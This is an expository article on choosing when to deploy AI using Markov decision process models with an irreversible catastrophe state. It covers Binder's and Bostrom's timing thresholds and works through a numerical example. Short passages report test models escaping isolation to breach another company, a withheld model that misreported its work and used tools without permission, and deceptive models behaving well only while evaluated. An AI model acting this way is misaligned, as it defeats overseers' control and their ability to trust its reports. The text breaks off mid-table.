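# Choosing when and how to deploy AI: Markov decision process models with a catastrophe state

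## Deployment as a Markov decision process

A company that has trained a new AI system must decide whether to release it, to whom, and when. Early release brings revenue and useful services sooner, but it also exposes the public to undiscovered faults, some of which another year of safety work might remove. Governments that license or restrict such systems face the same choice. A developer can repair most mistakes by patching or withdrawing the product. The mathematical literature concentrates on mistakes that nobody can repair, which it calls catastrophes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, define it more widely, as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare.

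A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model for repeated choices under uncertainty, in which the current state and the action taken determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a deployment problem, the state represents how dangerous the system currently is. The decision-maker can hold the system back, release it to a few users or release it fully, and one possible next state is a catastrophe that the process can never leave. People who accept this framework still disagree about how much weight to give catastrophe, whether its probability needs a fixed limit, how much a developer can learn before committing, and how the presence of rivals changes the calculation.

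### The parts of the model

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by a finite set of states with a starting state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state describes everything about the present that affects the future. For a developer with an unreleased system, the state can be a single number, the release risk p, which is the probability that full release now leads to catastrophe. The transition probability P(x, a, x′) is the chance that taking action a in state x leads to state x′, and these chances sum to one for each state and action. The reward R(x, a) is the numerical benefit the decision-maker gets this year from taking action a in state x.

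The Markov assumption is that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. This is less restrictive than it seems, because if the number of years of past testing matters, the modeller can include it in the state, though this increases the number of states.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. "Hold while the release risk is above 10%, release otherwise" is a policy, but "Release in 2028" is one only if the date is part of the state. More general policies can depend on the whole history or choose actions at random, but Suilen and colleagues explain that for many objectives the decision-maker loses nothing by using only policies that do neither.

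Rewards arrive over many years, so the model needs an exchange rate between them. The discount factor, β, is the weight given to next year's reward relative to this year's. With β = 0.97, a reward ten years away counts for about 74% of the same reward today. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected sum of all rewards from that state onward, each discounted back to the present. Write V(x) for the highest value that any policy can reach from x. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

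$$V(x) = \max_a \Big\{ R(x,a) + \beta \sum_{x'} P(x,a,x')\,V(x') \Big\}$$

The value of a state is this year's reward from the best available action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. The best action is the one that makes this total largest, and it may not be the one with the largest immediate reward.

V appears on both sides of the equation. One way to solve it is value iteration, which starts with every value at zero, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new values, and repeats. After n rounds, each value is the best that the decision-maker can do from that state with n years left. Because β is below one, each further year adds less, and the values converge. The best policy then takes, in each state, the action that attains the maximum. For deployment, this reduces a question about the whole future to whether to release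 now or wait a year and then act as well as possible.

### A state with no exit

The model represents catastrophe as an absorbing state, which the process never leaves once it enters, whatever the decision-maker does. The state gives zero reward, so its Bellman equation is V = 0 + βV, and with β below one the only solution is zero. A modeller who thinks catastrophe is worse than the end of all reward can instead give the state a value of −K, where K is the catastrophe cost. The simplest models set K to zero.

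Developers cannot rely on trial and error to learn the risk of entering an absorbing catastrophe state, which has no exit. The transition probabilities are often unknown beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves its policy by acting and observing the results, they have to come from data, as Suilen and colleagues point out. The learner tries an action, sees where it leads, and later tries it again or tries something else. Until a catastrophe happens, its frequency in the developer's own record is zero, whatever the true risk. Once it happens, the developer learns that the action was dangerous, but no remaining action makes any difference.

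A record of safe releases is also weak evidence that the risk per release is low. If each release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, fifty releases will all be safe about 61% of the time. At a risk of 0.1%, the figure is 95%. Fifty safe releases therefore shift the odds toward the lower risk by a factor of only about 1.6, although the two risks differ tenfold.

People can learn directly from errors they can recover from. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI has since introduced a new monitoring system and required its engineers to use stronger guardrails in testing, as Mint reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. This is ordinary trial and error, and it was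 possible because everyone involved could still act the week after. Evidence about an absorbing catastrophe has to come indirectly, from lesser accidents like this one, tests, or small-scale exposure.

### Origins in environmental economics

Economists studied this structure half a century ago, with pollution in place of AI. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, asked how fast society should consume a good such as nuclear energy when its by-products might suddenly cause a disaster. Cropper assumed that the pollutant does no serious harm until it passes an unknown threshold, at which point society's consumption, and with it utility (the economist's measure of welfare), drops to zero. Most pollution models of the time instead let the damage rise smoothly with the amount of pollutant.

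Her paper treats two cases. In the first, catastrophe is temporary. Radioactive waste decays, and spending on clean-up can reduce it further, so a society that has crossed the threshold can get back below it. In the second, society depends on a natural resource with no substitute and an unknown total stock. Once the stock runs out, consumption stays at zero permanently, which Cropper observes amounts to cutting off the planning horizon. In MDP terms, the second case has an absorbing state with a value of zero.

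A planner who knows the size of the resource stock and discounts the future uses less of it each year. Cropper found that when the size is unknown, it can be best to use more each year, and society may even exhaust the resource sooner than it would with full knowledge. Whether an irreversible loss of unknown timing calls for more restraint or less therefore depends on how the risk responds to what the planner does.

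Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, combined the two cases. In their model, pollution builds up and clears through natural renewal, as in the first case, but collapse is irreversible, as in the second. The risk of collapse stays the same or increases as pollution rises, and it is avoidable because it depends on society's choices.

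Gan places his model of AI development in this line of research. Unlike the pollution models, it includes a stock of safety knowledge that scales down the danger. A laboratory builds this knowledge with computing power that it could otherwise use to train stronger models or serve customers. Safety knowledge gives the developer a reason to delay deployment. A release that is too dangerous today may be acceptable after several years of safety research, although the developer forgoes reward while it waits.

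### Yearly risk as extra discounting

Waiting has a second price if the world is dangerous for other reasons. Let m be the background risk, the yearly probability of catastrophe from other causes while the system is held back. A war or an engineered pandemic might be such a cause, or another developer's system. Consider a developer who holds forever, collects a reward r at the start of each year, and faces the same m every year. The Bellman equation becomes

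$$V = r + \beta\big[(1-m)V + m \cdot 0\big]$$

The last term vanishes because catastrophe is worth zero, which leaves V = r + bV with b = β(1 − m). Hence V = r/(1 − b). A less patient developer who faced no risk, with discount factor b instead of β, would get the same value. Cropper noted the general result, already known from earlier work on planning with an unknown end date, that an uncertain horizon has the same effect as a certain one with an additional discount.

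This small yearly adjustment has a large cumulative effect. With β = 0.97 and m = 0.5%, b is 0.96515. One unit of reward a year forever is worth 33.3 without the background risk and 28.7 with it, so a yearly risk of half a percent removes about 14% of the value.

Much of the literature works in continuous time and uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. In an example from Gan, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise write the probability of surviving to date t as e raised to minus the cumulative hazard. If the hazard is a constant δ and the planner discounts at rate ρ, a reward at time t has weight e^(−ρt) × e^(−δt) = e^(−(ρ+δ)t), so the hazard is added to the discount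 rate.

This shortcut fails if catastrophe has a cost K, because the value of holding forever becomes (r − βmK)/(1 − b), and no change of discount factor reproduces the extra term for every r. If m varies from year to year, so does b. The shortcut also requires the risk to be independent of the decision-maker's actions, and this condition fails in most deployment problems. If a successful release would end the background risk, no single discount factor covers the whole problem, because the choice of action determines how heavily the future is discounted.

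Discounting can also hide a large cumulative risk. A risk of 0.5% a year compounds to 22% over fifty years and 39% over a hundred. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that long-run survival has a positive probability only if the cumulative hazard is finite. Under a constant positive hazard it is infinite, so holding forever ends in catastrophe with certainty. But at 0.5% a year the average wait is 200 years, and with β = 0.97 a reward that far off counts for about 0.2% of its face value, so a catastrophe then barely lowers the discounted sum.

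### State risk and transition risk

The background risk m accrues for as long as the developer waits. The release risk p comes with a single act. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made this distinction standard, under the names of state risk and step risk, and many writers now call the second kind transition risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a short reference entry, illustrates state risk with asteroids: the chance of a large impact by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029, simply because there is more time for it to happen. A transition risk depends on making the move, and in general not on how long the move takes. ("State" in these phrases means a condition that the world is in. In an MDP, state risk is the chance of falling into catastrophe during a year in which the decision-maker stays put.)

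*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classifies the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a transition risk. Total risk would jump and then probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the new system could prevent all other catastrophes. On this view, a successful step brings direct benefits and also ends the state risk.

Changing the pace of progress affects state risk and transition risk differently. Gan finds that a slowdown, which spreads the same gain in capability over more months, adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A full pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise find that getting through a dangerous period faster reduces state risk, but that where progress consists of a series of separate gambles, taking them sooner leaves the total danger unchanged.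 Delay alone therefore makes no step safer, and it helps only if someone uses the time to lower p by enough to outweigh the state risk that builds up meanwhile and the reward forgone.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that a growing literature treats standing still as perfectly safe. Standing still is risky if dangerous technology already exists. In an MDP for deployment, correcting this assumption means setting m above zero.

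It is debatable whether releasing an AI system is a state risk or a transition risk. Gan classes the danger from a model already in use as state risk, because the longer the model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions, and reserves transition risk for the training of stronger models. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, give three reasons why a dangerous fault might not appear immediately after release: a deceptive model might behave well until it is no longer being evaluated, some harms take time to develop, and outsiders find ways to extend a model's abilities long after its launch. Treating release as a single gamble assumes that the fault does appear immediately, so a modeller who accepts these reasons can add a yearly hazard after release. With β = 0.97, a hazard of 0.5% a year lowers the value of a reward of 2 a year forever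 from 66.7 to 57.4.

### The three actions in practice

In September 2026 OpenAI launched several models in the ordinary way, but late in the month it chose not to release another, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reports its work to the user. OpenAI had aimed for an October launch, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. According to the same report, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. The company said it would concentrate on the safety of future models.

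In the decision process, this counts as a hold, since OpenAI gave up the reward from a better product and turned to work that should make a later release safer. The example differs from the decision process in two ways. First, OpenAI dropped this system and moved on to its successors, so p has to describe the best system a developer has at the time. Second, a system withheld from the public may still be running inside the company. Mint noted that many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. The background risk m covers only other causes, so accounting for internal use requires another term for the danger from the held system itself.

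Limited release covers the many options between withholding a system and opening it to everyone. O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, and a developer can combine them. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company learns that opposition forces have used its model to destabilise a small country's government. It responds by capping hourly prompts for everyone except pre-approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. All such restrictions depend on the developer controlling access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can run a copy and the restrictions become largely unenforceable, which leaves the decision-maker with fewer actions.

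General releases are the usual outcome. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A developer can also release a model to everyone but withhold one feature, which can blur the line between general and limited release. In an MDP with three actions, the modeller has to classify such a release as one or the other, unless they treat each capability as a separate decision.

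### The running example

We can use a small numerical example to compare different views of catastrophe on the same figures. A developer has a system whose release risk starts at p = 20%. The discount factor is β = 0.97, the background risk is m = 0.5% a year, and the value of catastrophe is K = 0. Each year the developer picks one of three actions, and the reward for that year comes at the start of the year.

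| Action | Reward | Chance of catastrophe in the first year | Release risk a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 0.5% | 16% |
| Limited release | 1.3 | about 3.5% | 13% |
| Full release | 2 every year, if it succeeds | 20%, at once | does not apply |

Holding gives the developer a year of safety work, which lowers the release risk, p, by the safety progress, s = 20%. Under limited release, the developer earns a higher reward and learns more, which cuts p by 35% a year, but exposing real users to the system adds a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.15p, or 3% in the first year. The background risk also continues, since the system is still held back from general use. Full release succeeds or fails once, immediately, before the first reward. Failure ends all reward, while success gives the developer a reward of 2 a year forever and removes the background risk, in line with the view that a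 successful step ends the other dangers.

With b = β(1 − m) = 0.96515 as before, the Bellman equation for a system not yet fully released is

$$V(p) = \max\Big\{\, 1 + b\,V(0.8p),\;\; 1.3 + b\,(1-0.15p)\,V(0.65p),\;\; (1-p)\,\frac{2}{1-\beta} \,\Big\}$$

The terms inside the braces are the values of holding, limited release and full release, in that order. The developer can switch between holding and limited release each year. Full release is irreversible here, which is a simplification, because a developer that controls access can still shut down a released model.

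Neither way of waiting is clearly better. Four years of holding lower the release risk from 20% to 8.2%, while four years of limited release lower it to 3.6% and yield a higher reward each year. However, the limited release itself has about a 6.9% chance of causing the catastrophe during those four years. Both ways of waiting also carry a background risk of about 2% over the same period.

All of these figures are illustrative. The unit of reward is arbitrary. As long as catastrophe is worth 0, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The probabilities are harder to defend because nobody has measured how much danger a year of safety research removes, and Gan makes this gap central to his analysis. His far more detailed scenario relies on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, the group puts the chance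 of losing control at 75% over an eighteen-month, full-speed push to build AI that dominates top human experts. The starting risk of 20% is no better supported than that figure.

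## Weighing catastrophe as a cost

The most direct way to solve the running example is to treat catastrophe like any other outcome and give it a finite value. On this expected-value view, the developer finds the policy with the largest expected discounted reward by solving the Bellman equation.

A finite value implies an exchange rate between danger and reward. Let V, written without a state, be the value of a successful full release, which is 2/(1 − β) = 66.7 in the running example. With K = 0, each extra percentage point of risk at the moment of release lowers the developer's expected value by 0.67, so the developer should accept the extra point in return for anything worth more than that, such as one more year's reward of 1. A positive catastrophe cost K makes each point of risk more harmful, because failure then loses V + K, but a large enough reward would still justify any given risk.

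### Binder's model

Binder (2021) proposed a model of this choice that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes as minimalist. In the model, humanity faces a background rate of extinction and can build a superintelligent system at any time. If the system is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its makers intended, humanity reaches a "win-state" and achieves its full potential; otherwise, humanity goes extinct. The decision-maker wants only to maximise the probability of reaching the win-state, so the years before release have no value of their own and all win-states are equally good.

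Binder also assumes that an attempt to build the system always works. This assumption doesn't matter much if little is lost when an attempt fails, because the chance of failure then shrinks the gain or loss from trying without changing its sign. The model leaves out futures worse than extinction, which Binder says would be easy to include but would add some complexity.

Let S(t) be the probability that humanity survives to time t without releasing anything, and δ the background hazard, so that S falls at the rate δS. The probability of winning with a release at time t is

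$$W(t) = S(t)\,\big(1-p(t)\big)$$

The chance of a successful release changes at a rate of S(t) multiplied by −p′(t) − δ(1 − p(t)). The first term, −p′(t), is how fast safety work is lowering the release risk, and δ(1 − p(t)) is how fast background danger is reducing the chance of a successful release. Waiting helps as long as the first is larger, and the best time to release is when the two are equal. Since 1 − p cannot exceed one, waiting always helps while the release risk is falling by more than δ a year. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, another year of work is worth the wait whenever it lowers the release risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

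To get a number, Binder holds δ constant and lets the release risk decline exponentially at a rate λ from its starting value p₀:

$$W(t) = e^{-\delta t}\big(1-p_0e^{-\lambda t}\big)$$

The release risk now falls at speed λp, so the condition for the best moment is λp = δ(1 − p), which gives

$$p = \frac{\delta}{\delta+\lambda}$$

Under this threshold policy, humanity should wait while the release risk is above δ/(δ + λ) and release once it is below. The starting risk affects the length of the wait but not the threshold. With δ = 0.1% and λ = 10% a year, the threshold is about 1%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% is about 30 years. If δ is 1% instead, the threshold is about 9% and the wait is about 8 years. Binder considers all such figures very speculative, but was surprised at how easily a gamble of a few percent could be rational.

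If the background hazard never drops below some positive level, humanity should eventually release the system, however dangerous it remains, because waiting forever makes extinction certain. The chance that a release today would succeed also limits how long it is worth waiting. If that chance is 80%, humanity should not wait so long that its chance of surviving the wait falls below 80%, because even a perfectly safe system would then offer worse odds than releasing today. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, this rules out waiting more than about 223 years.

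The algebra is not specific to AI. Binder suggests that the same reasoning applies to biological capabilities that would raise the danger from disease for a while but then lower it permanently, and to geoengineering schemes that could themselves go wrong.

Other models of the same trade-off differ mainly in what they count as a gain. When the reward for success grows without limit, Bostrom's threshold has the same form as Binder's, but with ordinary mortality plus a discount rate in place of δ. In a model by Jones, which *The AI Dilemma* summarises, society chooses how long to run an AI that boosts growth but is risky.

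Gan uses Binder's condition to calculate how delaying the development of stronger models by one month would change cumulative hazard. The month of safety research lowers all later hazards by some fraction, which is multiplied by the total hazard still ahead. The hazard of standing still for that month is then subtracted. At the start of Gan's main scenario, a month of research at the usual level of effort lowers later hazards by about 8.6%, and the cumulative hazard ahead is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The product is 0.119. Standing still adds 0.002, so the delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117. This net reduction shrinks as development proceeds and turns negative after 15.9 months. By then the existing model is itself dangerous, and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

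Gan reports the risk of catastrophe alongside the services that customers lose, but stops short of combining them into an expected value. He therefore doesn't have to defend an exchange rate between the two, but his figures alone are not enough to decide whether a safer but slower policy is worth the lost services.

### Whose survival counts

The background hazard δ in Binder's model is the rate at which humanity might go extinct. Binder warns that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, which is always less secure than humanity's. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own δ near 1% even in fairly peaceful times, when the figure for humanity is 0.1%. It would then release once the risk fell to 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1%.

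Starting from 20% with λ = 10%, the government releases after about 8 years. Under humanity's lower background hazard, this gives about a 90% probability of a good outcome, whereas waiting the full 30 years would have given 96%. The government's choice is still correct in its own terms, because by its own estimate releasing after 8 years gives an 84% chance of a good outcome and waiting 30 years gives only 73%.

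Binder also concludes that publishing a safety technique can increase the total risk. Suppose a technique cuts the release risk from 15% to 5%, which is below the government's threshold but above humanity's. The government then releases a system that humanity should still hold back. But the technique does harm only if the government would otherwise have waited until somebody had a safer system to release, for example because its own safety work had stalled. If the risk would have kept falling smoothly without the technique, the government would have released at 9% a few years later, so releasing at 5% is an improvement.

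### Hold or release in the running example

Unlike Binder's decision-maker, the developer in the running example discounts the future and earns a reward while it holds. This yearly reward, u, is 1. If we set limited release aside for the moment, the developer can compare releasing now with holding for one year and then releasing.

Releasing now is worth (1 − p)V − pK, which is the same as V − p(V + K). If the developer holds for a year, it collects u at once. With probability 1 − m it reaches next year, when the release risk is down to (1 − s)p, and with probability m it loses everything to the background risk. With b = β(1 − m) as before, this plan is worth

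$$u + b\,\big[V-(1-s)\,p\,(V+K)\big] - \beta m K$$

Setting the two values equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{V(1-b)-u+\beta m K}{(V+K)\,\big(1-b(1-s)\big)}$$

The numerator is the net loss from delaying a perfectly safe system by a year. Delay loses V(1 − b) through discounting and background risk, and the reward from holding offsets part of that. The term βmK adds the expected loss from a background catastrophe during the year. The denominator is the benefit of delay per unit of release risk, which is the loss from a failed release multiplied by the share of that loss that waiting avoids. K appears in both places because a catastrophe can happen whether the developer waits or releases, so in this example a higher K lowers the threshold but cannot bring it to zero.

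Binder's result is a special case. V cancels out when holding earns no reward and K = 0. If there is also no discounting, the formula reduces to m/(m + s − ms), the yearly counterpart of δ/(δ + λ).

In the running example, V(1 − b) is 66.67 × 0.03485 = 2.323, and subtracting the holding reward of 1 gives a numerator of 1.323. The denominator is 66.67 × (1 − 0.96515 × 0.8) = 15.19, so the threshold is 1.323/15.19, or 8.7%. Under holding, the release risk first drops below 8.7% after four years, so the developer holds for four years and then releases.

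At the start, delaying release by a year gives the developer the holding reward of 1 and a cut in release risk worth 2.57. The developer loses 1.86 in postponed and endangered future reward, so the net gain from waiting is 1.72 (the figures are rounded). The safety benefit shrinks every year because the 20% cut applies to a smaller risk, while the loss grows slightly because a safer system is more valuable to release. The net gain from waiting another year falls to 1.11 in the second year, then 0.62 and 0.23. After four years it is −0.08.

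| Years held before full release | Release risk at that point | Expected value today | Total probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 53.3 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 16.0% | 55.0 | 16.4% |
| 2 | 12.8% | 56.1 | 13.7% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 56.7 | 11.6% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 56.9 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 56.8 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 54.3 | 6.9% |

The last column includes the background risk during the wait. Holding for four years halves the probability of catastrophe but raises the expected value by less than 7%, because the reward from the released system arrives four years later and the developer may not survive to collect it. The years after release are worth 53.1 today if the developer holds for four years and 53.3 if it releases at once, so the added safety and the delay almost cancel. Nearly all the benefit of holding comes from the rewards earned during those four years, which add 3.8.

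Expected value also changes little around the optimum. Holding for a fifth year would lower it by only 0.07 and would reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than a percentage point. A developer maximizing expected value should still release after four years, but it would lose little by being more cautious.

A decision-maker with Binder's objective cares only about reaching a successful release. On the same figures, they would use a threshold of 2.5% and wait ten years, with a total catastrophe probability of 6.9%. The developer in the running example stops waiting six years earlier because the extra safety is not worth postponing the reward.

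### Why one year ahead is enough

The threshold formula compares releasing now with releasing next year. It leaves out longer waits, such as two years or ten, so it needs a justification. In optimal stopping theory, the study of when to end a process that yields a payoff when it ends, this comparison is the one-stage look-ahead rule. Under this rule, as defined in the textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, the decision-maker stops as soon as stopping is worth at least as much as continuing for one stage and then stopping.

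The look-ahead rule can lead to releasing too early, but never too late. If waiting a year and then releasing is better than releasing now, releasing now cannot be the best plan. But even if releasing now is better than waiting a year, a longer wait might be better still. The chapter gives an example in which the payoff is 1 for stopping immediately, 0 for stopping at the next stage and 2 for stopping at the one after. A decision-maker who follows the rule stops immediately and gets 1, though waiting two stages would have given 2.

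Deployment could have the same feature if safety research progressed through breakthroughs. Suppose the release risk is 8%, a year of work leaves it unchanged, and a second year cuts it to 1%. With the rewards of the running example, releasing now is worth 61.3 and releasing in a year is worth 60.2, so a developer who looks only one year ahead releases now, even though releasing in two years would be worth 63.4.

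This cannot happen in the running example, because the release risk falls by the same fraction every year. Once it is below 8.7% it stays below, so a developer who prefers release to another year of holding would still prefer it at every later date. Stopping problems with this property are called monotone, and the chapter proves by backward induction that the one-stage rule is optimal for them if there is a final date. In the last year before that date, the one-year comparison covers every remaining option. If it favours release then, a developer one year earlier knows that waiting would mean releasing the next year, so the one-year comparison again covers every option worth considering. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present.

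Without a final date, the proof also requires that the value of the problem with a deadline approach the value with no deadline as the deadline moves further away. In the chapter's example of what can go wrong, the payoffs for stopping are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the payoff for never stopping is 2. A decision-maker who looks only one stage ahead stops at once and gets 1 instead of 2. Discounting rules this out in the running example, because whatever happens after year T adds at most 66.7 × bᵀ to today's value, and this bound shrinks to zero as T grows.

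*Optimal stopping*, a set of lecture notes, gives a related theorem that explains why the best policy is a threshold. A threshold policy is optimal if the advantage of a one-step delay rises with the state and a higher state today makes higher states more likely tomorrow. Both conditions hold here. The state is p, and the advantage of delay, 15.19p − 1.323, rises with p. If one system is more dangerous than another today, it will still be more dangerous after both receive a year of the same safety work. The notes apply the theorem to a product launch in which a firm's production costs fall while it waits, but competitors take the market. The firm should enter once the number of competitors reaches a certain level, which changes with the date.

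Binder's derivative is the continuous-time version of the same comparison. In *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules*, Ross (1969) proved that, under some regularity conditions, it is optimal to stop when the next instant brings no gain, if the process can never leave the set of states where this is true. His result allows for discounting. Binder's model meets the condition when δ and λ are constant. If they vary, the condition may fail, and Binder notes that the probability of success could start rising again after a long enough wait.

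Gan's scenario has an example of this kind, although it concerns when to begin a year-long pause in development. Under the basic assumptions, it is best to start immediately. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn early on later becomes useless, it is best to start in the tenth month. Comparing only neighbouring months would not be enough to find the best month.

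### Adding limited release

With limited release available, the developer has two ways of waiting, and a single comparison no longer gives the answer. The problem is still easy to solve, because both ways of waiting lower p and the value at any level of risk therefore depends only on values at lower levels. The developer can work backwards, starting at very low risk, where full release is clearly best, and using the values found there to work out those at higher risk.

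Full release remains the best action up to a release risk of about 6.6%, limited release is best from there to about 13.7%, and holding is best above that. A developer that starts at 20% therefore holds for two years, which lowers the risk to 12.8%. It then runs a limited release for two years, which lowers the risk to 8.3% and then 5.4%, and then releases fully. The table gives the value of each action at each of these points, assuming that the developer chooses optimally from the next year on.

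| Release risk | Hold | Limited release | Full release | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0% | 57.32 | 56.86 | 53.33 | Hold |
| 16.0% | 58.36 | 58.19 | 56.00 | Hold |
| 12.8% | 59.35 | 59.43 | 58.13 | Limited release |
| 8.3% | 61.08 | 61.40 | 61.12 | Limited release |
| 5.4% | 62.56 | 62.88 | 63.06 | Full release |

The order of the actions follows from how the example trades exposure against learning. A year of limited release cuts p by 35% but adds an exposure of 0.15p, so the net reduction is about 20%, the same as for a year of holding. If the developer will release fully next year in any case, limited release is the better choice this year, because it is just as safe overall and yields 0.3 more.

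When risk is high, the developer still has several years of waiting ahead, so much of the extra reduction in p from limited release would come anyway from work done in those years. The added exposure, however, comes now, when the system is most dangerous. At 20% risk, limited release loses 1.72 relative to holding through added exposure and gains only 0.96 from faster safety progress and 0.30 in extra reward, so holding is better by 0.46. At 12.8%, the loss from exposure falls to 1.14, while the gains are 0.92 from faster progress and the same 0.30 in reward, so limited release is better by 0.08.

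The option of limited release also lowers the risk at which the developer is ready to release fully, from 8.7% to 6.6%. When the risk is between those levels, it is worth delaying full release for another year of limited release, but not for another year of holding.

| Path from a release risk of 20% | Expected value | Total probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | 53.3 | 20.0% |
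| Hold for four years, then full release | 56.9 | 10.0% |
| Hold for two years, limited release for two, then full release | 57.3 | 10.2% |

The mixed path has the highest expected value, though it is slightly more dangerous than holding for four years. Its full release carries a 5.4% risk of catastrophe, compared with 8.2% after four years of holding, but its two years of limited release add about three percentage points. It has the higher value because the developer earns extra reward in those two years. That reward is worth 0.54 today, more than the 0.42 difference between the two paths, so holding for all four years would be better if limited release earned no more than holding.

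## The argument for accepting large risks

In the running example, the developer releases its system fully once the release risk falls below 9%, or below 7% if limited release is available. Bostrom argues that much higher risks can be worth accepting if the purpose is to benefit people alive today. He uses the same expected-value reasoning, but the background risk he counts is ordinary death from disease and old age, which superintelligent AI might largely prevent.

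### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient. Without it, the risk of dying on any given day is small, but it accumulates, and the patient can expect to live only a few more months. If the operation succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom rejects this comparison because a person who declines to play is safe.

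The patient also has to choose when to have the operation. A more skilful surgeon may become available next year, but the disease continues in the meantime. Similarly, another year of safety work makes releasing an AI less dangerous, but about 170,000 people die every day during the wait.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he leaves future generations for separate work. On this view, human extinction is bad because it kills everyone now living, most of whom would die within several decades anyway.

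### The go/no-go calculation

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

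$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any x below 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the cut-off would rise to 98.6%.

The cut-off depends heavily on the size of the gain. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, launching would be worthwhile up to a risk of 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the cut-off would rise to 67%.

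These figures give the risk at which launching now is better than never launching, but a society that can make the system safer by waiting has better options than either. Similarly, a patient might rightly prefer an operation with a 90% death rate to no operation, but would be foolish to have it this week if the rate will fall to 10% in a few years.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model adds the option to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. As in Binder's model, the release risk declines exponentially from p₀, here at rate r. If work removes a fraction s of the risk each year, then r = −ln(1 − s). The expected remaining life of a person alive today, if the launch happens at time t, is

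$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\big(1-p_0e^{-rt}\big)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the expected number of years lived before the launch. The second is the probability of living to see the launch, times the probability that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the release risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile:

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

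The best launch date is the moment when the falling risk reaches this threshold:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left[\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right]$$

If the expression in square brackets is one or less, the risk is already below the threshold and the best time to launch is now.

With the running example's safety progress of 20% a year, r is 0.223 and the threshold is 0.0243/0.248, or about 9.8%. The best delay is 3.2 years from a starting risk of 20%, and 7.3 years from 50%. About 8% of the people now alive would die during the shorter wait and 17% during the longer one. Even so, waiting gives a higher life expectancy than launching at once: about 1,169 years instead of 1,120 from a starting risk of 20%, and about 1,059 instead of 700 from 50%.

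Bostrom's 97% cut-off is the special case of this threshold in which safety work achieves nothing, so waiting never makes the system safer. In that case r is zero, and p* becomes 1 − m₁/m₀, which is 97%.

Binder's model has nearly the same threshold, δ/(δ + λ), but its background hazard is extinction, at perhaps 0.1% a year, while Bostrom's is individual death, at 2.5% a year. With the same safety progress, Binder's decision-maker would wait to deploy the system until the risk fell to about 0.4%. That takes 17 years from a starting risk of 20%, compared with 3 years in Bostrom's model. Most of the difference comes from whether the model counts the survival of humanity or of individuals.

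### Why fast and slow progress both favour early launch

The longest delays occur when safety progress is fairly slow but not negligible. The table gives Bostrom's best delays for two starting risks.

| Yearly cut in release risk | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 95% |
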